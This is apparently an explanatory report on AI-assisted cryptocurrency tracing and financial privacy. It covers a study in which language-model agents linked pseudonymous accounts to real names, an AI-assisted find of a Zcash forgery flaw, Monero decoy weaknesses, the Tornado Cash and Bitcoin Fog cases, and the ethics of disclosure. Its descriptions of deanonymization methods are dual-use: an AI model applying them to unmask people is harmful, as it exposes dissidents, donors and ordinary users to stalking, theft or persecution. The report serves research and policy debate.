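| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search stage only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| With detailed reasoning | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the full method matched about 445 people correctly and four or five incorrectly. The reasoning stage helped most at this strict setting, where it raised recall tenfold.

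The method also still worked fairly well as the number of candidates grew. At 90% precision, it found 68% of the matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. If the trend continued, it would find about 45% among a million, though nobody has tested this.

Lermen and colleagues attribute the change to lower cost rather than superhuman skill, since the models use clues that a skilled investigator would also recognize. They say the agent does in minutes what could take a person hours, which is a plausible estimate but not a timed comparison. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

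Another of their experiments shows that the limit on guessing applies to people as well as coins, since the models' success depended on how much people had revealed. The researchers split the movie discussions of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles each and tried to match the profiles by the users' opinions of films. At 90% precision, the same models matched 3.1% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both profiles, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

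### From an account to a payment

The study linked accounts to names and to each other. An investigator tracing a hidden payment also has to connect the person or account to that payment.

If a forum user writes that they paid for something in Monero last Tuesday, and an agent works out the user's name, the investigator has a name and a date but, unlike on Ethereum, no readable ledger to match them to. Agents may therefore widen the gap in traceability between transparent and private ledgers, because the facts they gather are more useful on transparent ones.

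An investigator can sometimes trace a payment without using the ledger. If a merchant's records already tie a Monero payment to a customer's pseudonym, and the customer uses the same pseudonym on a forum, an agent might identify the customer from the forum posts without having to break any cryptography. This is an inference from the account study, since nobody appears to have measured how often it would work.

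Real targets may also be harder to identify than the people in the study. Users who publish a link to their LinkedIn profile are probably less careful than those who want to hide a payment. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall estimate may be too high for this reason.

They expect precision to hold up better, but precision also depends on how many of the people searched for have a match. In the matching tests above, everyone had one. In a separate test on Reddit users, the researchers estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their method would find about 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

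The test was too small to establish that the method would keep its precision at 90% among a million people, 100 of whom had a match. The method would find nine of those 100, so it could wrongly match only one of the other 999,900 people. The researchers had about 5,000 people without a match to test it on. Even if the method made no mistakes on them, it could still make several hundred in a million. This matters for payments because an investigator who searches widely will mostly be looking at people who had nothing to do with the payment.

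Checking can also cost far more than searching. Suppose a person had spent half an hour verifying each of the 251 names the agent proposed in the web experiment. At $40 an hour, the checking would have cost $5,020, compared with $845 for the agent's search at $2.50 per profile. Each correct name would then have cost about $26 in total.

The researchers also ran their agent on published interviews with scientists whose names had been removed. It proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists, and the researchers judged nine to be right. They had no answer key, so they compared each interview with the scientist's public record by hand, and some answers remain uncertain even after this check.

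Tying a person to a wallet requires the same kind of judgment, because two people may share a wallet or someone may exaggerate a purchase online. Wu and colleagues likewise want an analyst to verify the links their model finds through Tornado Cash.

### Forged coins in Zcash

The limit on guessing assumes that the cryptography works. A flaw in it might reveal what the ledger is meant to hide, and AI models can now help find such flaws. But the clearest example in a private cryptocurrency was a flaw that would have let an attacker forge coins and would not have exposed anyone's payments.

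In April 2026 Shielded Labs, a nonprofit that funds Zcash development, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby to look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May. Hornby used the model in a targeted review of Orchard, then Zcash's main shielded pool, and found a critical flaw the next day. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that Hornby and the model wrote a program that created unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network. The flaw had been there since Orchard opened in May 2022, and leading cryptographers had missed it in years of review.

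The zero-knowledge property of Zcash's proofs keeps payments private. The proofs also need soundness, which means that nobody can prove a false statement, such as that they have the right to spend a coin when they don't.

Hornby's flaw broke soundness. An attacker could have spent the same shielded coin many times, each time with a different nullifier, so the network would not have detected the repetition. An attacker who already had certain private details of another user's coin could also have stolen it. The zero-knowledge property was intact, so the flaw would not have revealed who had paid whom. The official advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), rates the impact on integrity as high and the impact on confidentiality as none.

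Orchard's privacy still worked, so forged payments would look exactly like legitimate ones, and nobody can tell from the cryptography alone whether anyone used the flaw before June 2026. Wilcox and colleagues consider past forgery unlikely, since few people had the skill and opportunity to find the flaw, but they say users should not have to rely on their judgment.

Within the Zcash community, Wilcox and colleagues warn of unlimited counterfeiting inside Orchard, while a notice on the community forum, *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, stresses that the total supply was safe and that the flaw did not affect privacy in any pool. The notice cites the turnstile, a rule that tracks each pool's balance and limits how much can leave.

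Both accounts can be right. Suppose Orchard holds 100 real coins and a forger creates 50 more inside it. The turnstile allows only 100 coins to leave. If the forger withdraws 50 first, the honest owners can withdraw only half of their coins, even though the total supply is unchanged.

The discovery is good evidence that AI can save an expert time, but weak evidence that it can replace one, because Hornby knew Zcash well and had built his own software and prompts around the model. He had been using AI tools since April and found the flaw one day after the new model came out, which suggests the model made a difference. But no published comparison shows whether an older model, or Hornby alone, would have found it.

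### Do audits favor attackers or defenders?

After the discovery, Anthropic used Claude Mythos, another of its models, to search Zcash for other flaws, at the request of Shielded Labs. On 12 June Zooko Wilcox, Zcash's founder, announced that the audit "did not find any more serious bugs in the Zcash protocol", as quoted in Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Anthropic AI Audit Found No Serious Protocol Bugs* (2026). Shielded Labs supplied the prompts and promised more details, according to MEXC's *Zcash Gets Rare Relief As Mythos Finds No New Protocol Flaws* (2026).

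How reassuring this is depends on what share of serious flaws such an audit usually finds. Suppose there was a 30% chance before the audit that Zcash had another serious flaw. If the audit would catch such a flaw 70% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 11%. If it would catch one 20% of the time, the chance is still about 26%. Wilcox's announcement did not include a detection rate or specify whether the audit covered leaks of private information as well as ways to forge coins.

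Other checks that summer concentrated on forgery. zkSecurity (2026), an auditing company, assigned two consultants to Orchard and its proof software for a week, with soundness as a primary focus. Developers also formally verified Orchard's successor, Ironwood, proving mathematically that its design has certain properties. According to Zcash co-founder Sean Bowe, quoted by The Block, this rules out undetectable counterfeiting in the new pool. The proof does not show that wallets and network connections protect users' privacy.

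An AI model that reviews code well could plausibly find flaws that expose users, since careful reviewers can find mistakes like Monero's ten-block bug in public code. No AI discovery of such a flaw in Monero or Zcash appears to have been published. An AI audit of Monero was planned by June 2026, according to the OECD's *AI Uncovers Critical Zcash Vulnerability, Triggers Market Turmoil* (2026).

The security specialist Manuel Aráoz argues that AI favors attackers, because they need only one flaw while defenders must fix them all. Unchained's *AI-assisted audit uncovers critical Zcash Orchard vulnerability* presents the Zcash case as a counterexample, since the defenders found the flaw first and fixed it within days. One case is not enough to decide the question, and Eli Ben-Sasson, a cryptographer who co-founded Zcash, said the project had been lucky that a friendly researcher found the flaw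 first, according to InternetUA's *Нова ера хакерства* (2026).

Defenders also need to be able to change their software. On 6 December 2026, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254, the mathematical curve behind the proofs in Tornado Cash and Railgun, is no longer secure. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that today's computers are enough to attack it. The main danger is again forgery, because a single false proof could empty Tornado Cash, whose pools held about $444 million. Nobody can repair its contracts, because its designers made them unchangeable. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) reports no actual attack and mentions no role for AI in finding the weakness.

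When a flaw exposes users, even a quick repair may come too late. Fixing Orchard stopped anyone from using its flaw to forge more coins, whereas fixing Monero's ten-block bug protected only new payments. The older ones remained on the ledger for researchers to trace. An audit can protect payments from this kind of flaw only if it finds the flaw before people make them.

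## What does cheaper tracing mean for financial privacy?

Cheaper tracing helps victims and police follow stolen money, but it also exposes people who have lawful reasons to keep their payments private. Unlike most other tracers, police can compel an exchange to name its customers. Abusive governments have the same power and may care less whether the tracing is accurate.

In this section, deanonymization means linking a payment to a real person, except where the text refers to a mixer's deposits and withdrawals.

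### What victims and investigators gain

Victims reported more than $9 billion in losses from digital asset fraud to the FBI's complaint center in 2024, including $5.8 billion from investment scams, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report to Congress from the Secretary of the Treasury on Innovative Technologies* (2026). The Treasury also attributes at least $2.8 billion in thefts between January 2024 and September 2025 to North Korea, which uses such money to fund its weapons programs.

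North Korean thieves often swap stolen coins for others, put them through a mixer, gather them in their own wallets and mix them again before cashing out. An investigator who loses the trail doesn't know which exchange to ask to freeze the funds. Even an uncertain link can be useful at this stage, because a lead that is right half the time may still get a request to the right exchange before the money leaves.

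Old records can help too. The hacker who stole from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016 sent part of the proceeds through darknet markets and mixers, but US authorities recovered most of the stolen bitcoins in 2022.

Supporters of strict rules can also argue that lawful users help criminals hide, even unintentionally, because each lawful deposit in a mixer makes stolen deposits harder to trace. The Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets* says proposed legislation leaves a "Tornado Cash loophole" that lets mixers escape sanctions even when they are known to launder billions for terrorists, rogue states and cartels.

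Better tracing through mixers might still miss much of the stolen money. The Treasury counted about $1.6 billion that had moved since May 2020 from mixers into more than 50 bridges, services that transfer coins between blockchains. That figure leaves out money that took other routes, but it is small compared with the $9 billion in fraud reported in a single year. Criminals also use exchanges in countries with weak rules, where an investigator may see where the money went but be unable to get the customer's name.

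### Lawful reasons to hide a payment

The U.S. Treasury accepts that people may use mixers to keep their wealth, business payments and charitable donations off a public ledger. It expects more people may want this as they start using digital assets for everyday shopping. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, wrote on Twitter in August 2022 that he had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine.

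Defenders of mixers can point out that they want privacy close to what bank customers already have. A bank can see its customers' statements, as can authorities with the power to demand them, but once somebody connects a Bitcoin address to a name, everyone can see that user's payments, including employers, competitors and former spouses.

It is unclear how much mixer use is lawful. According to Wu and Bear, a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that about 70% of Tornado Cash's volume before the 2022 sanctions was not illicit. But the US government cited $7 billion in laundered funds when it imposed the sanctions. If that $7 billion was the illicit 30%, Tornado Cash's total volume would have been more than $23 billion. Prosecutors later accused its co-founder Roman Storm of helping to launder more than $1 billion, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer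 Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). The $7 billion figure probably includes lawful money.

### Who was too cheap to trace?

Cheaper tracing matters most for people who were not worth the effort before. Suppose an agency has $100,000 to spend, and naming the person behind a payment takes a specialist 50 hours at $40 an hour. The agency can investigate 50 people. The earlier estimate for online accounts was $26 per correct name, including human checking. At that cost, the agency could name more than 3,800 people. Nobody has shown that hidden payments can be traced that cheaply, but if they could, an agency that now investigates a few suspects could monitor a whole movement's donors.

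Cheaper tracing would also help some victims of small frauds. Police may not spend $2,000 to trace a $1,500 fraud, but they would pay a specialist to trace a billion-dollar theft even without cheaper tracing.

Thieves could use cheaper tracing to choose their targets. A robber who finds a wallet holding a large sum still needs to know where its owner lives, and a name from a forum post or leaked customer record can help him find out.

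A government that persecutes its critics may be the most dangerous tracer. Like the police in a democracy, it can demand records from exchanges and internet providers on its territory, but it doesn't need evidence that would convince an independent court. Guesses at the source of a Monero payment from coin ages alone are right about one time in four, which is too unreliable for a prosecutor. But a regime that could name the owners of the guessed coins might question all of them.

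The conflict over financial privacy is partly about who holds customer records. Keeping these records helps police return stolen money, but it also creates a list of customers that a thief or a later government would want.

### Old payments stay exposed

A bank can usually delete its records after a legal retention period, commonly five years, but nobody can delete a payment from a blockchain. A tracing method found later therefore works on earlier payments too.

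Monero users who chose decoys in 2015 could not have known that researchers would work out most of their real spends two years later. Developers then protected new payments but could not change the old ones. FCMP++ will also leave existing rings unchanged.

Even a small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of someone finding a method that exposes a given payment is q each year, the chance that it happens within n years is

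1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a payment has a 3% chance of being exposed each year, it has a 46% chance of being exposed within 20 years. The 3% is a made-up figure. The real one is unknown and would vary between payments, since those linked to outside records are easier to trace.

The law and the government may also change during those 20 years, so a donation that was legal and harmless when someone made it may become dangerous. People who want to use old payments for blackmail or persecution can wait, while victims of theft usually need the trail within hours or days. A link found years later can still help a victim, as it did in the Bitfinex recovery, but in that case the thief had kept most of the coins.

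The decision to publish a tracing method is also harder because the method can be used on past payments. Publication can lead to a fix that protects future payments, but it can expose earlier ones that the fix can't protect.

### Bitcoin Fog and the reliability of tracing

The case against Roman Sterlingov, a Swedish national whom US authorities arrested in April 2021, tested commercial tracing in court. Prosecutors accused him of running Bitcoin Fog, an early custodial mixer. According to the journalists L33tz and Baydakova, the government said the service had processed close to $336 million in bitcoin, of which $78 million (23%) was related to darknet markets. The rest was not necessarily lawful.

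As described earlier, investigators found the administrator by tracing bitcoins that had paid for the website's hosting. Some of the evidence came from Reactor, software sold by Chainalysis that groups addresses and labels their likely owners. Reactor is proprietary, so outsiders can't inspect how it works as they could with a published method.

Shortly before the 2024 trial, the judge considered whether the jury could hear expert testimony based on Reactor. According to the legal blog Money Laundering News, the judge applied the standard from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a Supreme Court case about scientific evidence. Under *Daubert*, a judge may ask whether experts can test a method, whether others have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards govern its use, and whether specialists generally accept it.

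Tracing errors are especially hard to assess because doing so requires cases where the true answer is known. Such cases are easier to find on Bitcoin, where an exchange can confirm which addresses are its own, than on Monero.

The judge let the jury hear the evidence, and the jury found Sterlingov guilty of conspiracy to commit money laundering and of violating money transmission laws. The court sentenced him to 12.5 years. Keely (2025) reported in *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence* that the defense mainly argued on appeal that prosecutors had not tied Sterlingov to a crime in Washington, D.C., and that they had relied on circumstantial forensic evidence.

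The appeals court heard the case in May 2026 and later upheld the conviction. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the court found that the government had introduced "sufficiently reliable forensic evidence" to link Sterlingov to the mixer and had adequately connected the conduct to Washington.

This ruling is a significant victory for commercial tracing, but it doesn't establish an error rate. US appeals courts normally ask whether the trial judge acted reasonably in admitting expert evidence, rather than reassessing the method themselves. The case also concerned Bitcoin's transparent ledger, so it gives little support to a guess about a Monero ring or a first-in-first-out match through Tornado Cash.

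### Wrong links outside a courtroom

Sterlingov could challenge the evidence with lawyers and expert witnesses, but someone whose exchange account stops working because a program has linked it to a theft usually can't. The customer may not even learn why the account stopped working, because US law forbids a financial institution from telling customers that it has reported them as suspicious.

Such mistakes are likely, because even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms, and the researchers in Brno found that a mixer can pay an innocent customer with a criminal's coins. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the Treasury's report acknowledges that tracing companies' data varies in depth and accuracy, and calls for better standards.

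The Treasury has also proposed a "hold law", which would give financial institutions temporary legal protection when they freeze suspicious digital assets, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *U.S. Treasury Recognizes Legitimate Uses for Crypto Mixers*. There is a good argument for this protection, because a thief can empty an account while an exchange is still checking the evidence, and an exchange that fears a lawsuit may hesitate to freeze it.

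The right standard of evidence depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose an account holds $10,000 that may be stolen. A freeze would save the victim $10,000 if the suspicion is right, and cost an innocent customer $500 in late rent and other expenses if it is wrong. If p is the probability that the money is stolen, freezing does more good than harm on average when

p × 10,000 > (1 − p) × 500,

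or when p is above about 4.8%. A weak link could justify a short freeze. If the exchange keeps the money for good, an innocent customer loses the full $10,000 and the threshold rises to 50%, even before counting the injustice of punishing somebody for nothing.

This supports quick freezes with strict time limits. It also shows the danger of legally protecting the exchange, because if the exchange doesn't have to pay the $500, it has less reason to check the link or release the money promptly.

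Language models could make wrongful suspicion of customers more or less common. The U.S. Treasury reports that financial institutions use AI to reduce false alarms, and are experimenting with it to investigate suspicious activity and draft the reports they file. Commercial tracing agents could also help a reviewer find evidence that clears a customer. But if a tool makes convincing reports easier to write without making them easier to verify, reviewers may miss more wrong links.

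### Monero and licensed exchanges

European lawmakers restricted businesses that handle private coins rather than the people who own them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), a law against money laundering and terrorist financing, bars licensed providers from offering accounts that use "anonymity-enhancing coins" from 10 July 2027. Daodu (2026) explains in *Bitcoin Transactions Are Public and Monero's Are Hidden* that individuals will still be able to hold Monero legally.

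Some exchanges acted well before the deadline. Binance delisted Monero worldwide on 20 February 2024, and Kraken ended Monero trading and deposits in the European Economic Area on 31 October 2024. Dubai's financial free zone has banned privacy tokens. A ban in the United States would need new legislation.

Regulators argue that an exchange has to screen deposits for criminal money, and that it can't do so if the ledger hides the sender and the amount. The rule is harder to apply to Zcash, which also has transparent addresses. An exchange might try to comply by refusing shielded payments, but it is unclear whether supervisors would accept this.

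In *Anamorphic Monero Transactions*, Cinal, Kubiak and colleagues (2025) also questioned how the rules would work for Monero. They found flaws in the legislation and technical problems that could undermine either exchanges' compliance or Monero's anonymity.

Delisting may make some investigations harder. An exchange that verifies its customers is one of the few places where a Monero payment can be linked to a name. If buyers move to services that keep no records, police lose that source. Some of ShapeShift's Monero customers presumably went elsewhere when it began requiring verified accounts. Delisting also discourages casual users, whose payments help hide everyone else's.

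### Tornado Cash after sanctions

The US Treasury's August 2022 sanctions on Tornado Cash offer the best evidence of what happens when a government restricts a privacy tool. Wu and Bear found that daily transactions on the main version of Tornado Cash fell by 97%, and average activity across all Ethereum privacy systems fell by 48%. Many people who had never used Tornado Cash evidently decided that similar tools were too risky.

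The mix of users changed too. The share of Tornado Cash depositors who had received their funds from a centralized exchange fell from about 14% before the sanctions to less than 3% afterwards, while the share funded by addresses with no known owner rose from 76% to 95%. Wu and Bear conclude that legitimate users left while criminals adapted. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it, because lawful users worried about the sanctions could have moved coins from an exchange through an extra address before depositing them.

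It is also unclear to what extent criminals have stopped using mixers. Wu and Bear cite a study that found that attackers used Tornado Cash in 78% of Ethereum-related security incidents up to mid-2025, but they write that the most sophisticated criminals had largely abandoned mixers by then. The Treasury's 2026 report, however, describes North Korea's hackers as particularly adept at using mixers.

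The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, after a federal appeals court ruled that smart contracts nobody can change are not "property" the government can block under sanctions law. Laundering money through Tornado Cash was still illegal after the ruling, and the criminal case against Storm continued.

On 6 August 2025, a jury convicted Storm of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiracy to commit money laundering and to violate sanctions, according to Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers*. Storm asked the judge for an acquittal in September 2025, and prosecutors sought a new trial on the two unresolved charges, which carry a maximum sentence of 40 years. In August 2026, with Storm's request still pending, the judge moved the retrial to 26 April 2027, The Block reported.

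US policy recognizes lawful reasons to use a mixer but leaves the people who build one uncertain about their liability. The rules are clearer for custodial mixers, which must register with the Treasury's financial crimes unit, keep records and report suspicious activity. The Treasury argues that a custodial mixer that complies could give investigators customers' names and other information on request. Its customers would depend on the operator to protect those records from theft and leaks.

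In 2023, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network proposed extra recordkeeping and reporting for transactions that involve mixers. In July 2025, a presidential working group recommended that the Treasury consider next steps on the proposal, taking both crime and privacy into account.

### Showing an auditor without showing everyone

Some private systems let users disclose selected information without trusting an operator. The simplest tool is a viewing key, which allows its holder to see payments but not to spend the money.

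Monero's viewing key is a, one of the two private keys behind Bob's published address. If he gives it to his accountant, she can recognize his incoming payments on the ledger and read their amounts. She can't spend the coins because that also requires his other key, b. She also can't compute their key images, so she can't determine from the viewing key alone which coins Bob has already spent. Zcash has viewing keys that can also reveal outgoing payments.

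Viewing keys are useful for audits, tax returns and charities that want to show donors what they received. But a user who shares a key cannot take it back. If the user's accountant is hacked five years later, the thief can read every payment the key covers, including those from before the user shared it. An exchange or a government could also demand the key as a condition of service.

A more limited form of disclosure lets users prove only that their money comes from an approved set of deposits. Suppose a pool contains ten equal deposits, two of them known to be stolen. A list-keeper publishes the other eight as the approved set. When Alice withdraws, she supplies a zero-knowledge proof that her deposit is among the eight, without revealing which one. The thief can't produce that proof. Alice's anonymity set shrinks from ten to eight, a loss of only about 0.3 bits.

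Wu and Bear describe two versions on Ethereum. Railgun checks deposits against blacklists as they enter, and users can later prove that their money passed. Privacy Pools, which launched in March 2025, accepts all deposits but requires the proof at withdrawal. The later check works better if a theft is discovered after the thief has deposited the money, because the list-keeper can still remove that deposit from the approved set.

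Both depend on tracing to decide which deposits are acceptable. Better tracing on transparent ledgers could therefore make this kind of privacy more practical by identifying stolen coins before they enter a pool, without exposing what honest users do afterwards.

It also gives the list-keepers considerable power. Wu and Bear point out that users have to trust these outside companies to be accurate and not to censor lawful activity. A wrong link in a company's database could shut an innocent person out. In Railgun, that person could also lose their privacy, because money that fails the check can return only to the address it came from.

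Voluntary proofs may become effectively compulsory. For example, in a pool with 95 honest users and five thieves, a randomly chosen user has a 5% chance of being a thief. If 85 of the honest users prove that their money is clean, the remaining 15 users include all five thieves, and the chance for each rises to 33%. An honest user who refuses on principle then looks much more suspicious, even though their own payments haven't changed.

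Users have so far favored Railgun over Privacy Pools, which had only 5% of the transactions on the three main Ethereum privacy systems in 2025, its first year. Large institutions moved $1.22 trillion in stablecoins (digital tokens tied to currencies such as the dollar) over two years, but only 0.013% of it, or about $160 million, entered any privacy system, according to an analysis that Wu and Bear cite.

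## When should tracing research be published?

The cases below support telling users and developers that a private cryptocurrency has a weakness. They usually also support explaining how the weakness works and how often tracing that exploits it gives wrong results. They give much less support to releasing ready-made tools or the identities those tools recover. Deciding when to publish is harder than in most security research, because a fix protects only new payments.

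In this section, deanonymization mostly means linking a Monero payment to the coin it spent. In the Tor study, it means linking a payment to an internet address, and in the study of online accounts, linking an account to a person.

### One estimate with two uses

Researchers call work dual-use if it can serve both helpful and harmful ends. A new way to open a common lock is dual-use, and almost everyone agrees that a burglar who uses it is doing wrong. People disagree about which uses of tracing are harmful. Monero's developers think an observer who identifies a spent coin has defeated a protection that dissidents and ordinary shoppers rely on. A detective following a ransom may think the observer has done something useful and that the developers do harm when they repair the weakness.

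OSPEAD, the statistical study of how long Monero users hold their coins, produced an estimate that both sides can use. According to Monero Observer, an observer who has it can pick the real coin in about 23.5% of rings made since August 2022. If wallets chose their decoys by the same estimate, the success rate would fall to 7.6%. A blind guess among 16 coins succeeds 6.25% of the time, so the repair would remove

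(23.5 − 7.6) ÷ (23.5 − 6.25) ≈ 92%

of the observer's advantage.

Developers could not have used the estimate and kept it secret, because Monero's wallet code is public and the new decoys would have to imitate real spending. Anyone could read the typical ages of real coins from the repaired code and use them to guess which coin was really spent in each older ring. A repair of this kind therefore helps observers trace past payments even if nobody publishes the research behind it.

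### OSPEAD's long delay

On 16 September 2021, the researcher Rucknium sent a 28-page encrypted document to Monero's channel for confidential reports. It described a practical attack and outlined the repair. Nine days later, Rucknium (2021), in *OSPEAD*, asked donors for 171 units of Monero's currency to fund the work. The proposal publicly disclosed that coin ages leaked information, but it left out the attack because Rucknium wanted to develop a defense first.

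Rucknium expected the work to take 11.5 weeks of full-time labor and thought that wallets could adopt the new method of choosing decoys without a hard fork, since the network's rules don't specify a method. But by March 2024, a funding proposal on Monero's site (Monero, 2024) had warned that developers could probably make the change safely only at a hard fork, because using several methods at once might itself endanger privacy. When the documents and code came out in April 2025, the defense existed, but wallets were still using the old method.

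The release gave users a figure that the 2021 notice had not, 1 in 4.2, which let them judge how serious the already known weakness in coin ages was. It also let outsiders look for mistakes. Rucknium had complained in 2021 that no qualified statistician who wanted to protect users had ever reviewed Monero's privacy, and OSPEAD had not yet gone through formal peer review. A July 2025 proposal on Monero's website (Monero, 2025) included preparing a paper on OSPEAD for a privacy journal.

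Publishing the estimate harmed people who had already made their payments, because observers without the skill to produce it could now download it and apply it to years of old rings. How much this harmed them depends on whether capable observers already had their own version. Rucknium thought in 2021 that they might have one, but outsiders cannot find out.

### Two decoy bugs

In 2021, Monero announced a flaw in its decoy selection while the flaw was still in the official wallet, according to CoinDesk's *Bug Found in Decoy Algorithm for Privacy Coin Monero* (2021). The flaw affected people who spent coins within about 20 minutes of receiving them.

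Developers handled the ten-block bug of 2023 in the opposite order, repairing it in April and publishing a full explanation in June. jeffro256 (2023) wrote in *Post-Mortem of 10-Block-Old Decoy Selection Bug* that developers found the bug by accident while trying to fix an endless loop in the same code. Anyone who looked carefully at the ages of ring members could have found it much earlier, so a tracing company might have noticed the pattern years before the developers did and said nothing.

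Security researchers usually prefer to wait until a flaw is repaired before publishing it, because attackers can do little with it afterwards. This argument is weaker for a permanent ledger, because payments made before the repair stay exposed. Suppose a wallet flaw exposes 100 payments a day. A researcher finds it after 1,000 days, and the repair takes another 50. If she publishes only after the repair, 105,000 payments will be exposed, and anyone can then trace them. If she publishes at once and half the affected users stop making payments until the repair, only 102,500 payments will be exposed, but observers can start tracing the first 100,000 payments 50 days sooner.

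Waiting gives the earlier payers only 50 more days of privacy and leaves 2,500 later payers worse off. The delay could matter a great deal to someone in immediate danger, who might use it to get away. It matters less if the danger is that a future government will look up old donations.

It would be better to warn users without explaining the flaw, but this isn't always possible. Observers can also use a warning about coins spent in their first 20 minutes to learn which coins to look for. The 2021 notice about OSPEAD revealed less, because an observer who knew that ages leaked information still had to estimate them.

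Even after a repair, developers may not know when it is safe to publish. Monero's team can't see which wallet version people are using, and many wallets from other makers rely on the same code. After the repaired version came out, jeffro256 had to use a jump in the number of ten-block-old coins in rings to infer that users were upgrading.

TRM Labs later published the study in which its researchers used the bug to trace old payments. The study could not expose users of repaired wallets, and it made the method's measured error rates public. But it also gave investigators a reason to re-examine older payments.

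### Experiments on live networks

Shi and colleagues, whose July 2026 study found a weakness in how Monero uses Tor, ran some of their experiments on Monero's main network and the live Tor network. In a careless test, the researchers' nodes could spread false information to strangers' computers or record who was making payments.

As a precaution, the researchers aimed the tests at nodes they had set up themselves. In one experiment, their nodes did not pass on the addresses the researchers had created, to avoid contaminating the rest of the network. They also ran that experiment at a tenth of the size they envisaged for a real attack, citing ethics and limited resources, and shrank the target's address lists to match. These limits protected other users but left more doubt about whether the full-sized attack would work as well.

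The 2026 paper proposes repairs for each stage of the attack but does not mention notifying Monero's or Tor's developers before publication. The researchers may have done so without reporting it. Some of them had also published a four-page paper in 2024 on Monero payments sent over Tor, so the general problem was not new. Still, readers can't tell whether the developers had time to prepare, and the main repair requires changing how Monero's nodes forward payments. A sentence stating when the developers were notified and how they responded would have resolved this uncertainty.

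### What the account study held back

Lermen and colleagues, who used language models to identify the owners of online accounts, published their method in outline along with its success rates. They withheld the web-searching agent, its exact prompts and tool settings, the matching code, the processed data and the names it found. An ethics board at ETH Zurich, the university that led the work, approved the study.

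They also avoided unmasking people who were still anonymous on Hacker News or Reddit. They made an exception for the published interviews with scientists, where another researcher had already shown that people could be identified.

Their reason for publishing was that anyone with moderate skill could already do the same with public models, so silence would leave users unaware without stopping attackers. Withholding the code still makes tracing harder for a stalker who can't program, who might use a finished tool but never build one. It may protect few other people if the method is so easy to rebuild, and it makes the results harder for other researchers to reproduce.

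Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block this use, because each step of their method looks harmless by itself. They expect some benefit from models that refuse to identify people and from websites that limit bulk downloads of users' posts. Downloading thousands of profiles is easier to notice than asking a model to summarize one.

An agent that gathers evidence about a Monero payment would have the same difficulty, because it couldn't tell from a request to compare two forum accounts whether the person asking is an investigator, a robber or a researcher.

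### Tracing that outsiders cannot check

The US tax agency has paid for Monero tracing without making the results public. In 2020 it sought tools, data, source code and algorithms to help its cybercrime agents trace Monero and payments made outside Bitcoin's main ledger, according to CoinGeek's *The IRS offers $625,000 for Monero, Layer 2 tracking software*. The award notice from the IRS (2020), dated 30 September, names Chainalysis and Integra FEC as the contractors and caps the amount at $625,000.

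Neither company appears to have published a method or an error rate from this work. A year later, Rucknium mentioned a report that Chainalysis was privately claiming to get useful leads from Monero payments, and advised "healthy skepticism". Leads can be useful even if most are wrong, so the claim could be true even if the company had nothing better than age-based guessing.

Investigators have a reason to keep weaknesses in Monero secret. If they publish one, the developers will repair it, and the police will lose a way to follow stolen money.

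Secrecy also has drawbacks for investigators. Hammad and Victor pointed out that the P2Pool heuristic fails, but outsiders can't do this for a secret method. An agency using a flawed method may waste months on false leads or question the wrong person. If a case reaches trial, the defense may also ask for the method's error rate.

Open research also lets more people trace payments than a government contract does. After publication, the payer's former spouse, a thief or a foreign government can trace a payment that perhaps only a well-funded agency could trace before. Whether this wider access is worse depends partly on how much one trusts the agency.

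### Who should hear first?

Security researchers have a standard procedure for reporting flaws, called coordinated or responsible disclosure. The researcher first reports the flaw privately and sets a deadline after which they will publish it. *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research* (Koch, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) compares responsible disclosure with two alternatives. A researcher can tell only the people responsible for the flawed system, who may ignore the report, or tell everyone at once, which gives attackers a head start.

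They found that 16 of 23 security papers reported such a notification, compared with 4 of 19 privacy papers. The privacy papers came from a search for terms used in data protection law, so they are weak evidence about tracing studies. Koch and colleagues place Möser and colleagues' Monero study between the two fields. The study appeared in the journal of a symposium whose ethics rules have mentioned privacy attacks since 2020 but do not require disclosure.

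The procedure works best if one organization can make the repair. Rucknium reported that unusual fees were exposing users of the Exodus wallet, and the problem was resolved. Repairing Monero itself can involve volunteer developers, the makers of other wallets, exchanges and people who run nodes. Trail of Bits' *5 reasons to strive for better disclosure processes* (2024) warns that coordinating a disclosure becomes much more work as the number of software makers grows, because they have to agree on timing. Two makers form only one pair that must coordinate, but ten form 45. Each additional person who knows about the flaw may also leak it.

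Nobody can repair some systems, such as Tornado Cash. Reporting a flaw in its contracts privately would achieve little, whereas publishing it would at least let users leave.

Decentralized projects can still adapt the procedure. Bitcoin Optech's *Responsible disclosures* uses a broad definition for Bitcoin software, in which the person who finds a problem informs developers, affected users and the public in a way that limits harm. It leaves unclear cases to be decided on the available facts rather than by a fixed deadline.

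The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, offers more general guidance for computer research. It has four principles: respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and public interest. Each is hard to apply to a ledger used by pseudonymous people all over the world:

- Respect for persons normally means asking for consent, but a researcher can't ask the payers without first finding out who they are.
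- Beneficence means increasing benefits and reducing harms, but people disagree about which of the two a successful trace is.
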